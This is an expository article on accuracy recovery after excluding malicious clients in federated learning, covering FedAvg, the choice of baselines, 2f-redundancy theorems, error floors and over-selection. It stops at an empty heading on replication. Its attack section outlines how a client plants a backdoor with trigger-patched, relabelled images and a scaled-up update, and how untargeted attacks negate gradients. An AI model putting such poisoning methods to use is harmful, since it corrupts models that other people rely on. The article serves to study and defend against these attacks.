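# Accuracy recovery after removing malicious updates in federated learning

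## Federated training, malicious updates and the choice of a clean baseline

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. A central server keeps the shared model, called the global model. The parties, called clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and developed it for the text and photographs on people's phones. Google now uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and the bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Hospitals that cannot pool patient records are also natural clients.

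Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check how a client produced the change it sent, and some clients may send changes meant to damage the model. If the server excludes them, the model's accuracy may return to what training without an attack would have given, or it may recover only partly. The extent of the recovery depends on the attack, the remedy and the attack-free training run used for comparison, for which there are at least three reasonable choices.

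### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server sends the current model, a long list of numbers $w_t$, to the clients, or to a random selection of them if there are too many to ask. Client $i$ trains this model on its own $m_i$ examples. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest), moves the model a short step the other way, and goes on to the next batch. McMahan and colleagues let each client make several passes over its data before replying, because on phones communication is expensive and computation nearly free. The client ends up with a model $w_i$, and its update is the difference $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$. The server averages the updates of all $n$ clients, weighting each by the client's share of the data:

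$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \Delta_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n}.$$

If only some clients take part in the round, the sum and the weights cover only those clients. Averaging the clients' models instead of their updates gives the same result, since the weights add up to one. Papers usually abbreviate this rule as FedAvg.

The averaging rule does not limit how much one client can change the result. Client $a$ can make the averaged update equal any vector $v$ by sending $(v - \sum_{i \neq a} p_i \Delta_i)/p_a$. If it has a hundredth of the data, this vector must be roughly a hundred times as long as an honest update, but the formula does not reject long vectors. A client that does not know the others' updates cannot produce $v$ exactly, but it can still send an update large enough to outweigh them.

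How much this matters in practice depends on how many clients are malicious and how often the server picks one. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research exaggerates the threat to very large federations. The usual assumption that a quarter of clients are malicious would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under plain averaging fell only from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients trained on falsified labels. A consortium of six hospitals lacks this protection because a single malicious member would make up a sixth of its clients.

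Honest updates also differ from one another, which is the main reason why removing malicious ones is hard. The goal of training is to minimise the weighted sum $\sum_i p_i F_i(w)$, where $F_i(w)$ is the model's average error on client $i$'s data. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, each $F_i$ would match the overall error in expectation. But one person's phone holds that person's photographs, so $F_i$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall error. Such differences between the clients' data distributions are called heterogeneity, and the data is called "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heterogeneity from a second source of disagreement, the random noise that comes from small batches and small local datasets. Larger batches reduce this noise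 but not heterogeneity.

Heterogeneity widens the range of updates that an honest client might plausibly send, and a malicious update can fall within that range, making it harder for the server to detect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured the effect in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. In one of their set-ups, on the MNIST handwritten digits, uneven data lowered the average accuracy without any attack only from 96.9% to 93.7%. Under model-poisoning attacks, a server that took the median of the updates averaged 91.9% with evenly mixed data and 52.3% with uneven data. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested defences on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious. On uneven data, the worst-case accuracy of the rival defences was often about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. *ProDiGy* proposes its own defence, so its comparison calls for some caution, but the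 results are consistent with the independent benchmark.

### What the attacker wants, and when the server steps in

From here on, a malicious client is one that may send any update. Theoretical papers call such clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, and write $f$ for the maximum number of them. A malicious client can falsify its training data and then train normally (data poisoning), or it can write the harmful update directly (model poisoning).

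An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy on every kind of input. In the crudest version, the attacker computes an honest update and sends its negative. More careful attackers keep their updates within the spread of the honest ones and do a little harm each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model whose accuracy falls from 85% to between 78% and 82% under attack, a small drop but enough for a competitor to profit from.

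A targeted attack tries to change the model's answers on inputs the attacker chooses and leave its other answers unchanged. The best-known kind is the backdoor, described in *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The malicious client copies its training images, adds a trigger to each copy (such as a patch of white pixels in the corner), relabels the copies with the class the attacker wants, trains on the originals and the copies together, and scales up the resulting update before sending it. The attacker wants the final model to classify ordinary images as accurately as it would have without the attack, and to assign any image with the trigger to the chosen class.

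The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows that untargeted and targeted attacks can affect accuracy very differently. Averaged over their CIFAR-10 settings and defences, accuracy without an attack was 71.2%. An untargeted attack that sends random noise reduced it to 50.3%. BadNets, a simple backdoor attack, reduced it only to 69.7%, but its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that end up in the attacker's class, was 74.2%. Another targeted attack, which tries to replace the whole global model, reduced average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 69.9%.

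A model with a working backdoor can pass almost any test of accuracy recovery, because the backdoor hardly lowered its accuracy in the first place. Judging the removal of a targeted attack therefore also requires the attack success rate, including the rate for a clean model, which misclassifies some triggered images as the attacker's target class through ordinary error. When Cao and colleagues planted a backdoor in an MNIST model with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the attack success rate was 100%. Retraining without those clients reduced it to 1%.

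The server can exclude a malicious client's updates either as they arrive or after it has detected the client. In the first case, it judges each round's updates and leaves the suspicious ones out of the average, so they never affect the global model. (Some servers instead use a robust rule such as the median, which limits the influence of outliers without identifying malicious clients. Others give the same computation to several clients and compare the answers.) However, many detection methods need a client's updates from a number of rounds before they can decide, and as Cao and colleagues point out, the client has often poisoned the model by then. Excluding the client at that point stops its future updates but leaves the influence of its past ones in the model. The server cannot simply go back to an earlier copy, because it does not know in which round the attack began. The straightforward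 remedy is to train a new model from scratch with only the retained clients.

### Three baselines and an invented example

After removing what malicious updates it can, the server measures the model's accuracy on a test set. To judge whether accuracy has recovered, it needs a baseline for comparison, which could come from any of three training runs.

- The full-federation baseline is the accuracy when all $n$ clients take part honestly and the server averages their updates.
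- The honest-only baseline is the accuracy when only the honest clients take part, from the first round, and the server averages their updates.
- The same-rule baseline is the accuracy when only the honest clients take part but the server uses its defensive rule.

The following figures are invented. A federation has 100 clients, of which 20 are malicious.

| Run | Clients | Server's rule | Accuracy | Lead over the defended run |
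|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-federation baseline | 100, all honest | averaging | 92.0% | 1.9 points |
| Honest-only baseline | the 80 honest | averaging | 91.4% | 1.3 points |
| Same-rule baseline | the 80 honest | robust rule | 90.9% | 0.8 points |
| Defended run under attack | 80 honest, 20 malicious | robust rule | 90.1% | – |

If the operator had decided beforehand that a gap of up to one point counts as recovery, this model would count as recovered against the same-rule baseline but not against the other two. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim of recovery unless the report names the baseline.

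The three baselines also divide the total gap into parts with different causes:

$$\underbrace{92.0 - 90.1}_{1.9} = \underbrace{(92.0 - 91.4)}_{\text{lost data: } 0.6} + \underbrace{(91.4 - 90.9)}_{\text{defensive rule: } 0.5} + \underbrace{(90.9 - 90.1)}_{\text{residual harm: } 0.8}.$$

The 0.6 points are the accuracy the model would have gained from the 20 malicious clients' data if those clients had been honest. No filter can recover this loss, because the honest updates it would need never existed. The 0.5 points are the accuracy lost to the robust rule, which lowers accuracy even in rounds when nobody attacks. Only the last 0.8 points measure harm that got past the defence. This harm comes both from malicious updates that the rule let through and from honest updates that it treated differently because malicious ones were present.

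The first part assumes that the malicious clients have real data. Attackers can also inject fake clients that never held any. The full federation then consists only of the honest clients, so the lost-data term is zero.

The accuracy lost to the aggregation rule, even without an attack, varies widely between rules. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for averaging and the same for the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging. The median reaches 84.2%, while Krum, which keeps only one client's update, reaches 46.9%. A server using Krum could therefore stop every attack and still score far below a full-federation baseline.

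### The same split with real hospitals

The parts can be far more lopsided in real federations than in the invented example. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained models across groups of four and six hospitals, made each hospital the attacker in turn, and paired every attacked run with a control run without that hospital. In the control run, the absent hospital still drew its random numbers but did not train. For all but one of the attacks, the remaining hospitals therefore saw exactly the same batches in both runs, so the malicious updates alone caused the difference between the runs.

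One of these groups has six centres that classify images of skin lesions, and the largest centre holds 53.4% of the training images. In this example, the largest centre attacks, and the server takes the median of each parameter, counting every centre equally. Malkani's published averages give a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the separate classes) of 54.8% for all six centres under federated averaging, 38.9% for the five honest centres under averaging, 36.8% for those five under the median, and 33.0% under the median when the largest centre attacks. Of the total drop of 21.8 points, 15.9 come from losing the largest centre's data, 2.1 from switching to the median, and 3.8 from the harm the attack still does under the median.

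Most of the gap between 33.0% and 54.8% comes from losing more than half of the training data, so it does not show that the median failed. Even a perfect filter would not have reduced that part of the gap. The effect is clearer in the heart disease case, which has four hospitals. When the Cleveland hospital, with 41% of the patients, attacked a server that used the median, the loss of its data alone lowered accuracy by 19.1 points from the clean run under the same rule. The malicious updates then changed accuracy by +0.3 points, with an uncertainty of 0.5, so recovery was complete relative to a median baseline trained without Cleveland.

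The same-rule baseline can also show that a defence does not work. On the skin-lesion data, Malkani tried a weighted median, which weights each centre's update by its number of images. A centre with more than half the weight determines the median by itself, so when the largest centre attacked, the server adopted its malicious update. Under this rule, the model reached about 37.5% when trained by only the five honest centres, but fell to about 12% under attack, close to random guessing.

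These are small models in small groups, and losing half the data is an extreme case. The lost-data term should be much smaller in a federation of a hundred similar clients. Its size depends on how well the other clients' data can replace what is missing.

The split above removes the attacker's data first and then changes the server's rule, and the loss attributed to each step depends on that order. With all six centres honest, switching from federated averaging to the median lowers the score from 54.8% to 44.3%, and then removing the largest centre lowers it to 36.8%. In this order, the rule accounts for 10.5 points instead of 2.1, and the lost data for 7.5 instead of 15.9. Both orders are valid. The median already gives the largest centre less than half the influence it would have with an equal vote, so removing that centre afterwards lowers the score less. About half of the 10.5 points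 come from ignoring dataset sizes, since an unweighted average of all six centres scores 49.6%. The residual harm is 3.8 points in either order because it compares only the last two runs. This makes it the most robust of the three figures, while the other two mean little unless the order of calculation is given.

Parts of the gap can also be negative. On the heart data, a robust rule that clips long updates scored 73.4% when every hospital was honest, compared with 70.9% for unweighted averaging. On the skin data, a rule related to Krum scored 2.0 points higher under attack than in the control run, because rejecting the attacker's update forced it to include another centre that it otherwise dropped. A small total gap may therefore include a real harm offset by a chance gain, which is a good reason to publish the parts along with the total.

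A control run is a valid baseline only if the simulated attacker doesn't use the data that the control run lacks. Malkani left one attack out of the averages because the attacker built its malicious update from the mean of all honest updates, including the honest update its own client would have sent. The attacked run therefore got back some of the data missing from the control run, and the attack term was off by as much as 24.9 points.

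### Which baseline answers which question

To test whether its filter works, a server should compare the defended run with the same-rule baseline, which uses the same clients and the same rule but has no malicious updates. The full-federation baseline is the right comparison for measuring how much accuracy the model's users lost because of the attack, since their loss includes the effects of losing the attackers' data and of using the defence. The honest-only baseline shows the accuracy the server could reach if it knew which clients were malicious before training, dropped them and went back to plain averaging. In the invented example, which has 20 malicious clients, this baseline is 1.3 points above the defended run.

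Published work uses all of these baselines, often without specifying which. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) has 20 clients, five of them malicious, and uses averaging with all of them honest as its upper bound. Its method trims extreme values and adds random noise to protect privacy. The gap between this method and the upper bound therefore combines the effects of losing five clients' data, the trimming, the privacy noise and any remaining harm from the malicious updates. The baseline is suitable as an upper bound, but the gap cannot be used to measure how well the trimming worked.

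Cao and colleagues compare their repair method with retraining from scratch on the remaining clients, using the server's original aggregation rule. This is the honest-only baseline if the rule was averaging and the detector found every attacker, and the same-rule baseline if the rule was the median or the trimmed mean. The choice suits their aim of matching retraining with less work for the clients. But a repaired model can match the retrained one and still be inaccurate. When they made the clients' data extremely uneven, both retraining and their method had high error rates, and they explain that the aggregation rules are inaccurate on such data even without an attack.

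Any baseline must follow the same procedure as the run it is compared with, including the number of rounds, the division of data and the scoring method. Shejwalkar and colleagues define the impact of an attack as the best accuracy in any round without it minus the best accuracy in any round with it. Malkani averages the last three evaluations of each run. Either method works if applied to both runs, but comparing the best round of one with the final round of the other will produce a spurious gap. Gaps of under a point need repeated runs to distinguish them from chance. Nguyen and colleagues report each defence's performance both with and without an attack, which helps show how much performance is lost to the defence itself.

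In a simulation, all three baselines are available because the experimenter decides which clients are malicious and can run the same clients again with everyone honest. The operator of a live system cannot do this for the full federation, since nobody can make the attackers compute the updates they should have sent. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the provider in their handwriting example will never learn that 85% accuracy was possible and will assume that 78% or 82% is the best the data allow.

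The operator of a live system can produce the other two baselines by running the whole training again, but only if the operator knows which clients are honest. Detectors sometimes miss attackers, which then continue to do harm in the baseline run, and sometimes wrongly expel honest clients, whose data the run then lacks. Both mistakes tend to lower the baseline, which makes the recovery look better than it was.

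## When the remaining honest clients carry enough information

If the server knows which clients are malicious before training starts, it can train with only the honest clients, and its accuracy will match the honest-only baseline apart from chance differences between training runs. It will also match the full-federation baseline only if the excluded clients, had they been honest, would have contributed no information missing from the remaining clients' data.

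A server that does not know which clients are attackers needs even more information from the honest ones, because it must use their data both to train the model and to tell a correct model from a false one.

### What the excluded data would have added

Test error often falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples $N$. As an illustration, take a model whose error is proportional to $N^{-0.3}$ and stands at 8% with all the data. (The exponent is an assumption, and real ones vary from task to task.) If the server excludes clients with 20% of the examples, and those examples resemble everyone else's, the error rises to

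$$8\% \times 0.8^{-0.3} \approx 8.55\%.$$

Accuracy drops by 0.55 points, close to the 0.6 points attributed to lost data in the hypothetical federation of 100 clients. On the same curve, losing 1% of the data raises the error to 8.02%, and losing half raises it to 9.85%. A federation of similar clients can therefore exclude many of them with little loss of accuracy.

The curve no longer applies if an excluded client held data that no remaining client has. Suppose the task has ten classes, equally common in the test set, and one client holds only 1% of the training examples but all the examples of one class. Without that client, the model never learns the class and gets all its test images wrong. If it still scores 92% on the other nine classes, its overall accuracy is 82.8%, a loss of 9.2 points, compared with the 0.02 points the curve predicts. If the class makes up only 0.5% of the test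 images, the model still gets all of them wrong, but overall accuracy falls by less than half a point, and the problem is clear only from the accuracy on that class.

Before any attack, an operator can test whether accuracy depends on particular clients by training without one client, or without a random fifth of them, and comparing the accuracy on each class. Malkani did this for small groups in control runs that left out one hospital. Each omission requires a full training run, and the test works only with clients that the operator already trusts.

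### Unknown attackers and 2f-redundancy

When the server does not know which clients are malicious, its goal in theoretical work is usually the honest-only one, which is to find a model $w$ that minimises $\sum_{i \in H} F_i(w)$. Here $H$ is the set of honest clients and $F_i(w)$ is, as before, the model's average error on client $i$'s data. Such a model is called an honest optimum. The sum weights clients equally rather than by dataset size.

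Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, worked out exactly when a server can reach this goal. They assume that each $F_i$ is differentiable and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. The server can then always find an honest optimum if and only if the clients' data have a property called $2f$-redundancy. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, write it as

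$$\arg\min_w \sum_{i \in \hat S} F_i(w) = \arg\min_w \sum_{i \in S} F_i(w)$$

for every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients and every smaller group $\hat S$ inside it that has at least $n-2f$ members. In words, any $n-2f$ clients determine the same best model as any larger group that contains them. The number $f$ counts twice because the server can demand agreement from only $n-f$ clients, since the other $f$ may be malicious, and up to $f$ of the clients that do agree may be malicious too. Only $n-2f$ of them are certain to be honest.

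This does not require clients to hold the same data, as a small example shows. There are five clients, at most one of them malicious, so $n = 5$, $f = 1$ and $n - 2f = 3$. The model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. Each client holds one equation in $x$ and $y$, and its error is the squared difference between the equation's two sides.

| Client | Redundant data | Data without redundancy |
|---|---|---|
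| 1 | $x = 2$ | $x = 2$ |
| 2 | $y = 1$ | $y = 1$ |
| 3 | $x + y = 3$ | $x = 2$ |
| 4 | $x - y = 1$ | $y = 1$ |
| 5 | $2x = 4$ | $x = 2$ |

In the column of redundant data, all five equations hold at $(2, 1)$. No client can determine both parameters alone, and clients 1 and 5 cannot do it together, because their equations both fix only $x$. But any three clients include two whose lines cross at $(2, 1)$.

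Now suppose client 4 lies and reports $x - y = 5$. The server looks for four reports that agree. The reports from clients 1, 2, 3 and 5 agree at $(2, 1)$, and no group of four that includes client 4's equation has a common solution. No other lie would change the answer, because any group of four contains at least three honest clients, and their reports are enough to determine it.

The same attack works with the data in the last column, where client 4 reports $y = 7$. Clients 1, 2, 3 and 5 agree on $(2, 1)$, but clients 1, 3, 4 and 5 agree on $(2, 7)$. Either client 2 or client 4 is lying, and the server can't tell which from the reports. If it knew that client 4 was malicious, it could find the right answer from the four honest clients' reports.

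*Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (Liu and Vaidya, 2024) gives an equivalent form of the condition that is easier to check in such cases. Some model must be best for every client, and the true data of at least $2f+1$ clients must rule out any model that is not best for every client. Here $2f + 1 = 3$. With the redundant data, at least three clients' equations rule out each wrong point. In the last column, only the equations of clients 2 and 4 rule out $(2, 7)$, and once client 4 lies, only client 2 still rules it out.

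Replication has a similar bound. The server gives several clients the same computation, and it needs $2s+1$ copies to outvote $s$ wrong answers. Data redundancy instead depends on what different clients' data happen to have in common, without any copying.

### Why the condition is necessary

Liu and colleagues generalize the failed example in their proof. Suppose that redundancy fails, so that some group $S$ of $n-f$ clients has a different best model from a group $\hat S$ of at least $n-2f$ clients inside it. If the clients in $S$ are honest, malicious clients outside $S$ can invent data so that they and $\hat S$ form a second group of $n-f$ clients, whose best model lies on the opposite side of $\hat S$'s from that of $S$. The server can't tell from the reports which group is honest, so any single model it outputs is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

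The argument assumes that the server has complete knowledge of every error function the clients report, so more rounds of communication or a better algorithm cannot avoid its conclusion. Nothing helps when half or more of the clients are malicious, because they can then behave like a complete honest federation with different data.

Gupta and Vaidya's proof shows how strict the requirement is. Suppose that all $n$ clients are honest. The server must return a model that minimises their total error. But the same reports could have come from $n-1$ honest clients and one malicious client $i$ that happened to behave normally, so the model must also minimise the total error of the other $n-1$. The gradient of each total is zero at its minimum, so the gradient of client $i$'s own error, which is the difference between the two, must also be zero. Because that error is convex, the model is the best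 one for client $i$ alone, and the same reasoning applies to every other client.

Exact recovery therefore needs a single model that is optimal for every client's own data. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) uses this fact in an algorithm where each honest client keeps its estimate among the models that are best for its own data. The equations above satisfy the requirement. Liu and colleagues point out that clients whose examples come from the same distribution also satisfy it if $F_i$ means the expected error over that distribution, but that this is rare in practice. Even then, two finite samples from one distribution usually have slightly different best models.

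Redundancy makes recovery possible but not easy. To prove that a server can succeed, Liu and colleagues use a procedure in which every client sends the server its whole error function, which would reveal a great deal about the data that federated learning is supposed to keep private. The server then examines every group of $n-f$ clients. With 100 clients and up to 20 attackers, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ such groups.

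An algorithm that a federation could run needs stronger conditions. In *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2021), the clients train locally as in federated averaging, and the server discards the $f$ returned models that lie farthest from the current global model before averaging the rest. Given redundancy, the global model converges to the honest optimum if

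$$\frac{f}{n-f} \le \frac{\mu}{3L}.$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on how fast any honest client's gradient can change, and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the honest clients' average error. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$, a moderate ratio, the guarantee covers only 3 malicious clients out of 100. It also requires exact gradients. When clients compute gradients on small batches, an error can remain under the guarantee, and it grows with the variance of the gradient noise and with $f/(n-f)$.

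### Noisy data and approximate recovery

Real measurements would not give five equations that meet at exactly one point. Client 1 might have $x = 2.03$ and client 3 might have $x + y = 2.98$, and then each group of clients has a slightly different best model. Liu and colleagues therefore replace equality with a tolerance. The clients' data have $(2f, \varepsilon)$-redundancy if, for the same groups $S$ and $\hat S$ as before,

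$$\operatorname{dist}\Big(\arg\min_w \sum_{i \in S} F_i(w),\ \arg\min_w \sum_{i \in \hat S} F_i(w)\Big) \le \varepsilon.$$

The distance is the ordinary distance between two lists of parameters, or, if a group has several best models, the largest distance from a model in one set to the nearest model in the other. An algorithm is $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient if its output always lies within $\varepsilon$ of a best model for any $n-f$ honest clients. Liu and colleagues prove two results about the constants:

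- A deterministic algorithm can be $(f, \varepsilon)$-resilient only if the data have $(2f, \varepsilon)$-redundancy.
- If the data have $(2f, \varepsilon)$-redundancy, $(f, 2\varepsilon)$-resilience is achievable.

The factor of two comes from adding two distances of at most $\varepsilon$. The server picks the group of $n-f$ clients whose best model changes least when $f$ of them are removed. At least $n-2f$ members of that group are honest. The chosen model lies within $\varepsilon$ of the best model for those honest members, which in turn lies within $\varepsilon$ of the honest optimum. The two theorems leave the range between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ open. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers the exact condition.

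Liu and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with two parameters and six clients, one of them malicious. Without noise, any four clients would have determined the true parameters, $(1, 1)$. With noise, the data had redundancy with $\varepsilon = 0.0890$, and the honest optimum moved to $(1.0780, 0.9825)$. The malicious client reversed the sign of its gradients. Under two practical filters, one that drops the longest gradient and one that uses a trimmed mean, training ended 0.0239 and 0.0167 from the honest optimum, both well below $\varepsilon$. Noise in the honest clients' data caused a larger error, moving the honest optimum about 0.08 from the true parameters, and even a perfect defence would not have removed it.

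### Whose data the server may ignore

If the data have no useful redundancy, the server can still avoid complete failure, but some honest clients may have little influence on the result. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes a result by Su and Vaidya for models with a single parameter. The server can find the minimum of a weighted sum of the honest clients' errors, but it cannot choose the weights. It can keep at most $|H| - f$ of them clearly above zero, where $|H|$ is the number of honest clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, only 60 honest clients are certain to count, so the attackers can in effect silence the other 20.

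Gupta and Vaidya give a similar guarantee for models with many parameters. If errors are never negative and attackers are a minority, the server can find a model whose total error on all but $f$ of the honest clients is no larger than the lowest total error any model can achieve on all the honest clients. The guarantee does not limit the model's error for the $f$ omitted clients. If one of them is the only client with examples of some class, the result is the same as if the server had expelled that client.

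Even when nobody attacks, the server's aggregation rule can discard useful information from honest clients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on uneven data in which each successive digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, so the clients held enough information for that result. Taking the median of their updates reached 80.36%, because the model learned only the few most common digits.

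### The error floor under heterogeneity

Exact and approximate redundancy describe where the best models of different groups lie. A second line of theory starts instead from how much the honest clients' gradients disagree, and it yields a minimum error that no defence can promise to beat. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the disagreement with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $F_H$ be the average error over the honest clients. The numbers must satisfy, for every model $w$,

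$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients across clients. At the honest optimum, $\nabla F_H$ is zero, so $G^2$ must bound the variance that remains there. $B^2$ limits how fast the variance can increase as the model moves away from the optimum and the average gradient grows. Earlier work used $G$ alone, but Allouah and colleagues show that even for a problem as simple as least-squares regression, there may be no finite $G$ that bounds the variance without the $B$ term.

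They then prove two limits for smooth problems with curvature of at least $\mu$ and with $G > 0$. An algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

This fraction is the breakdown point. Below it, no algorithm can guarantee a model $\hat w$ whose excess error over the honest optimum $w^*$ is smaller than

$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2) f} \cdot G^2.$$

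The proof again relies on two possible sets of honest clients that the server cannot tell apart. $f$ clients have steep error functions centred on one model, $f$ have equally steep ones centred on another, and the remaining $n - 2f$ have almost flat ones. Either steep group could be the malicious one. The flat clients are honest in both cases, but their error barely changes with the model the server chooses, so they cannot show which group is honest, much as the three clients with information only about $x$ could not help determine $y$. $G$ limits how far apart the two centres can be, and $B$ limits how flat the flat clients' error functions can be relative to the others.

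When 20% of the clients are malicious and $B^2 = 0$, the breakdown point is 50% and the factor $f/(n - (2+B^2)f)$ is $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$. With $B^2 = 1$, the breakdown point falls to 33% and the factor rises to $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, so the floor is 50% higher for the same $G$ and $\mu$. The next table gives the factor for other cases.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Factor with 10% malicious | Factor with 20% malicious | Factor with 30% malicious |
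|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 | no guarantee |

With few attackers, $B$ hardly matters. Near the breakdown point, a small increase in the number of attackers or in $B$ multiplies the floor.

A good defence can come close to the lower bound on excess error. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with an ideal robust rule would end with an excess error at most four times that bound. They know of no rule that is quite ideal, but some existing combinations come within a constant factor of it, though they have a lower breakdown point.

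The experiments by Allouah and colleagues broadly agree with their theory. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. With all four robust rules they tried, training failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, although the older theory had put the limit at one half. In a regression experiment, their upper bound tracked the measured error well when few clients were malicious, but once more than a quarter were, the bound exceeded the error of the untrained model, so it was useless. $G$ and $B$ are also hard to measure. They could only approximate them on MNIST, even though they knew which clients were honest.

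### When one model fits every honest client

The floor is proportional to $G^2$, so it vanishes if $G$ can be zero. For convex errors, Allouah and colleagues show that the inequality holds with

$$G^2 = \frac{2}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla F_i(w^*)\|^2.$$

This is zero exactly when the honest optimum is also the best model for each honest client separately, which is the condition Gupta and Vaidya reached from the other direction. The clients' data may still differ greatly. Their gradients differ during training but all shrink to zero at the same model, and the range in which a malicious update can pass for an honest one shrinks with them.

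Large neural networks may come close to this condition. A model is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit all the training examples. If one setting of the parameters minimises every honest client's training error, every honest gradient is zero there. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that although heterogeneity in general rules out convergence to the exact optimum, a server can achieve it if the model is overparameterised or the heterogeneity is mild. Allouah and colleagues note that the proof for $G = 0$ still assumes that the malicious fraction is at most of order $1/B^2$.

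The equations without redundancy show why the second requirement matters. The point $(2, 1)$ fits every honest client, so $G = 0$, but one malicious client in five can still prevent the server from finding it. When client 4 is malicious, only one of the four honest clients has any information about $y$. If the model is off by an amount $d$ in $y$ alone, the mean of the squared honest gradients is proportional to $d^2/4$, while the square of their mean is proportional to $d^2/16$. The ratio of 4 equals $1 + B^2$, so $B^2 = 3$ and the breakdown point is one fifth, which equals the share of clients that are malicious.

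However, the breakdown point describes the worst case for a given $G$ and $B$, and particular problems can be easier. The redundant equations also have $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 3$ when client 4 lies, but searching all groups of four finds the right answer.

### From training error to test accuracy

All these results bound how far the server ends up from the honest optimum, either in the parameters or in the average loss on the honest clients' training data. Neither distance converts at a fixed rate into the accuracy gap, which is a difference in the share of test examples classified correctly. A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95 has a higher loss but makes the same decision. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class problem, the loss hardly changes but the decision does. Accuracy may therefore not drop at all, even when the floor on the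 distance is above zero.

A floor of zero does not guarantee accuracy. If no honest client has examples of a class, the honest optimum cannot recognise that class, and neither can a model that matches it exactly. The theorems guarantee only the honest-only goal, not the full-federation baseline.

In an overparameterised model, many different parameter settings can fit the honest training data equally well. All of them count as "exact recovery" in the sense of the theorems, but they can differ on new examples, and one may even contain a backdoor. If no honest client holds images with the attacker's trigger, a model that misclassifies only such images has the same error on the honest training data as a clean model, so exact recovery does not rule out an attack success rate of 100%.

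The guarantees are also weaker for neural networks than for the convex problems above. Neural networks have non-convex error functions, and for these Allouah and colleagues bound only the size of the gradient at the point where training ends. That point may not be near the best model.

### Inviting more clients than a round needs

Exclusions also shrink the round, which is a smaller problem and easier to fix. If the server samples 100 phones and its filter rejects 20, it averages only 80 updates, and the variance of the sampling noise in the average rises by about a quarter. The usual remedy is over-selection, in which the server invites more clients than it needs. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in Google's system for phones. Between 6% and 10% of the phones typically dropped out of a round, and the server invited about 130%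 of its target number. The extra phones were meant to cover failures and slow phones, but the same calculation applies to updates rejected as malicious.

If each client independently has a 20% chance of dropping out or being rejected, a server must invite $100/0.8 = 125$ clients to have 100 updates left on average. Because the number lost varies, fewer than 100 remain in almost half of all rounds. Inviting 137 clients leaves at least 100 updates in about 98% of rounds.

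When the server samples from a large population, larger rounds also reduce the risk of drawing a much higher fraction of attackers than the population contains. This matters because the limits on $f/n$ apply to the clients in the round. If 20% of all clients are malicious, a round of 10 has a 3% probability of containing at least five attackers, enough to defeat any rule that relies on an honest majority. The probability that a round of 50 contains at least 25 attackers is about two in a million.

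Over-selection does not change the expected share of attackers, since the extra invitations are as likely to go to malicious clients as the first ones were. It also doesn't help a group of six hospitals that all take part in every round already. It restores the number of updates but not the content of the rejected ones. If a filter keeps rejecting honest clients because their data are unusual, the server replaces them with clients whose data are typical. Every round then has its full 100 updates, but the model is never trained on the examples that only the rejected clients held.

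## Giving the same computation to several clients

The server cannot control how much the honest clients' data overlap, but if it can decide who computes what, it can create redundancy through replication, which means giving several clients the same computation and comparing their answers. When the computation has exactly one correct answer, all honest answers are identical, so if two answers differ, at least one is false. The server then no longer has to judge whether an unusual update is plausible.

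### Detecting a false answer and correcting it

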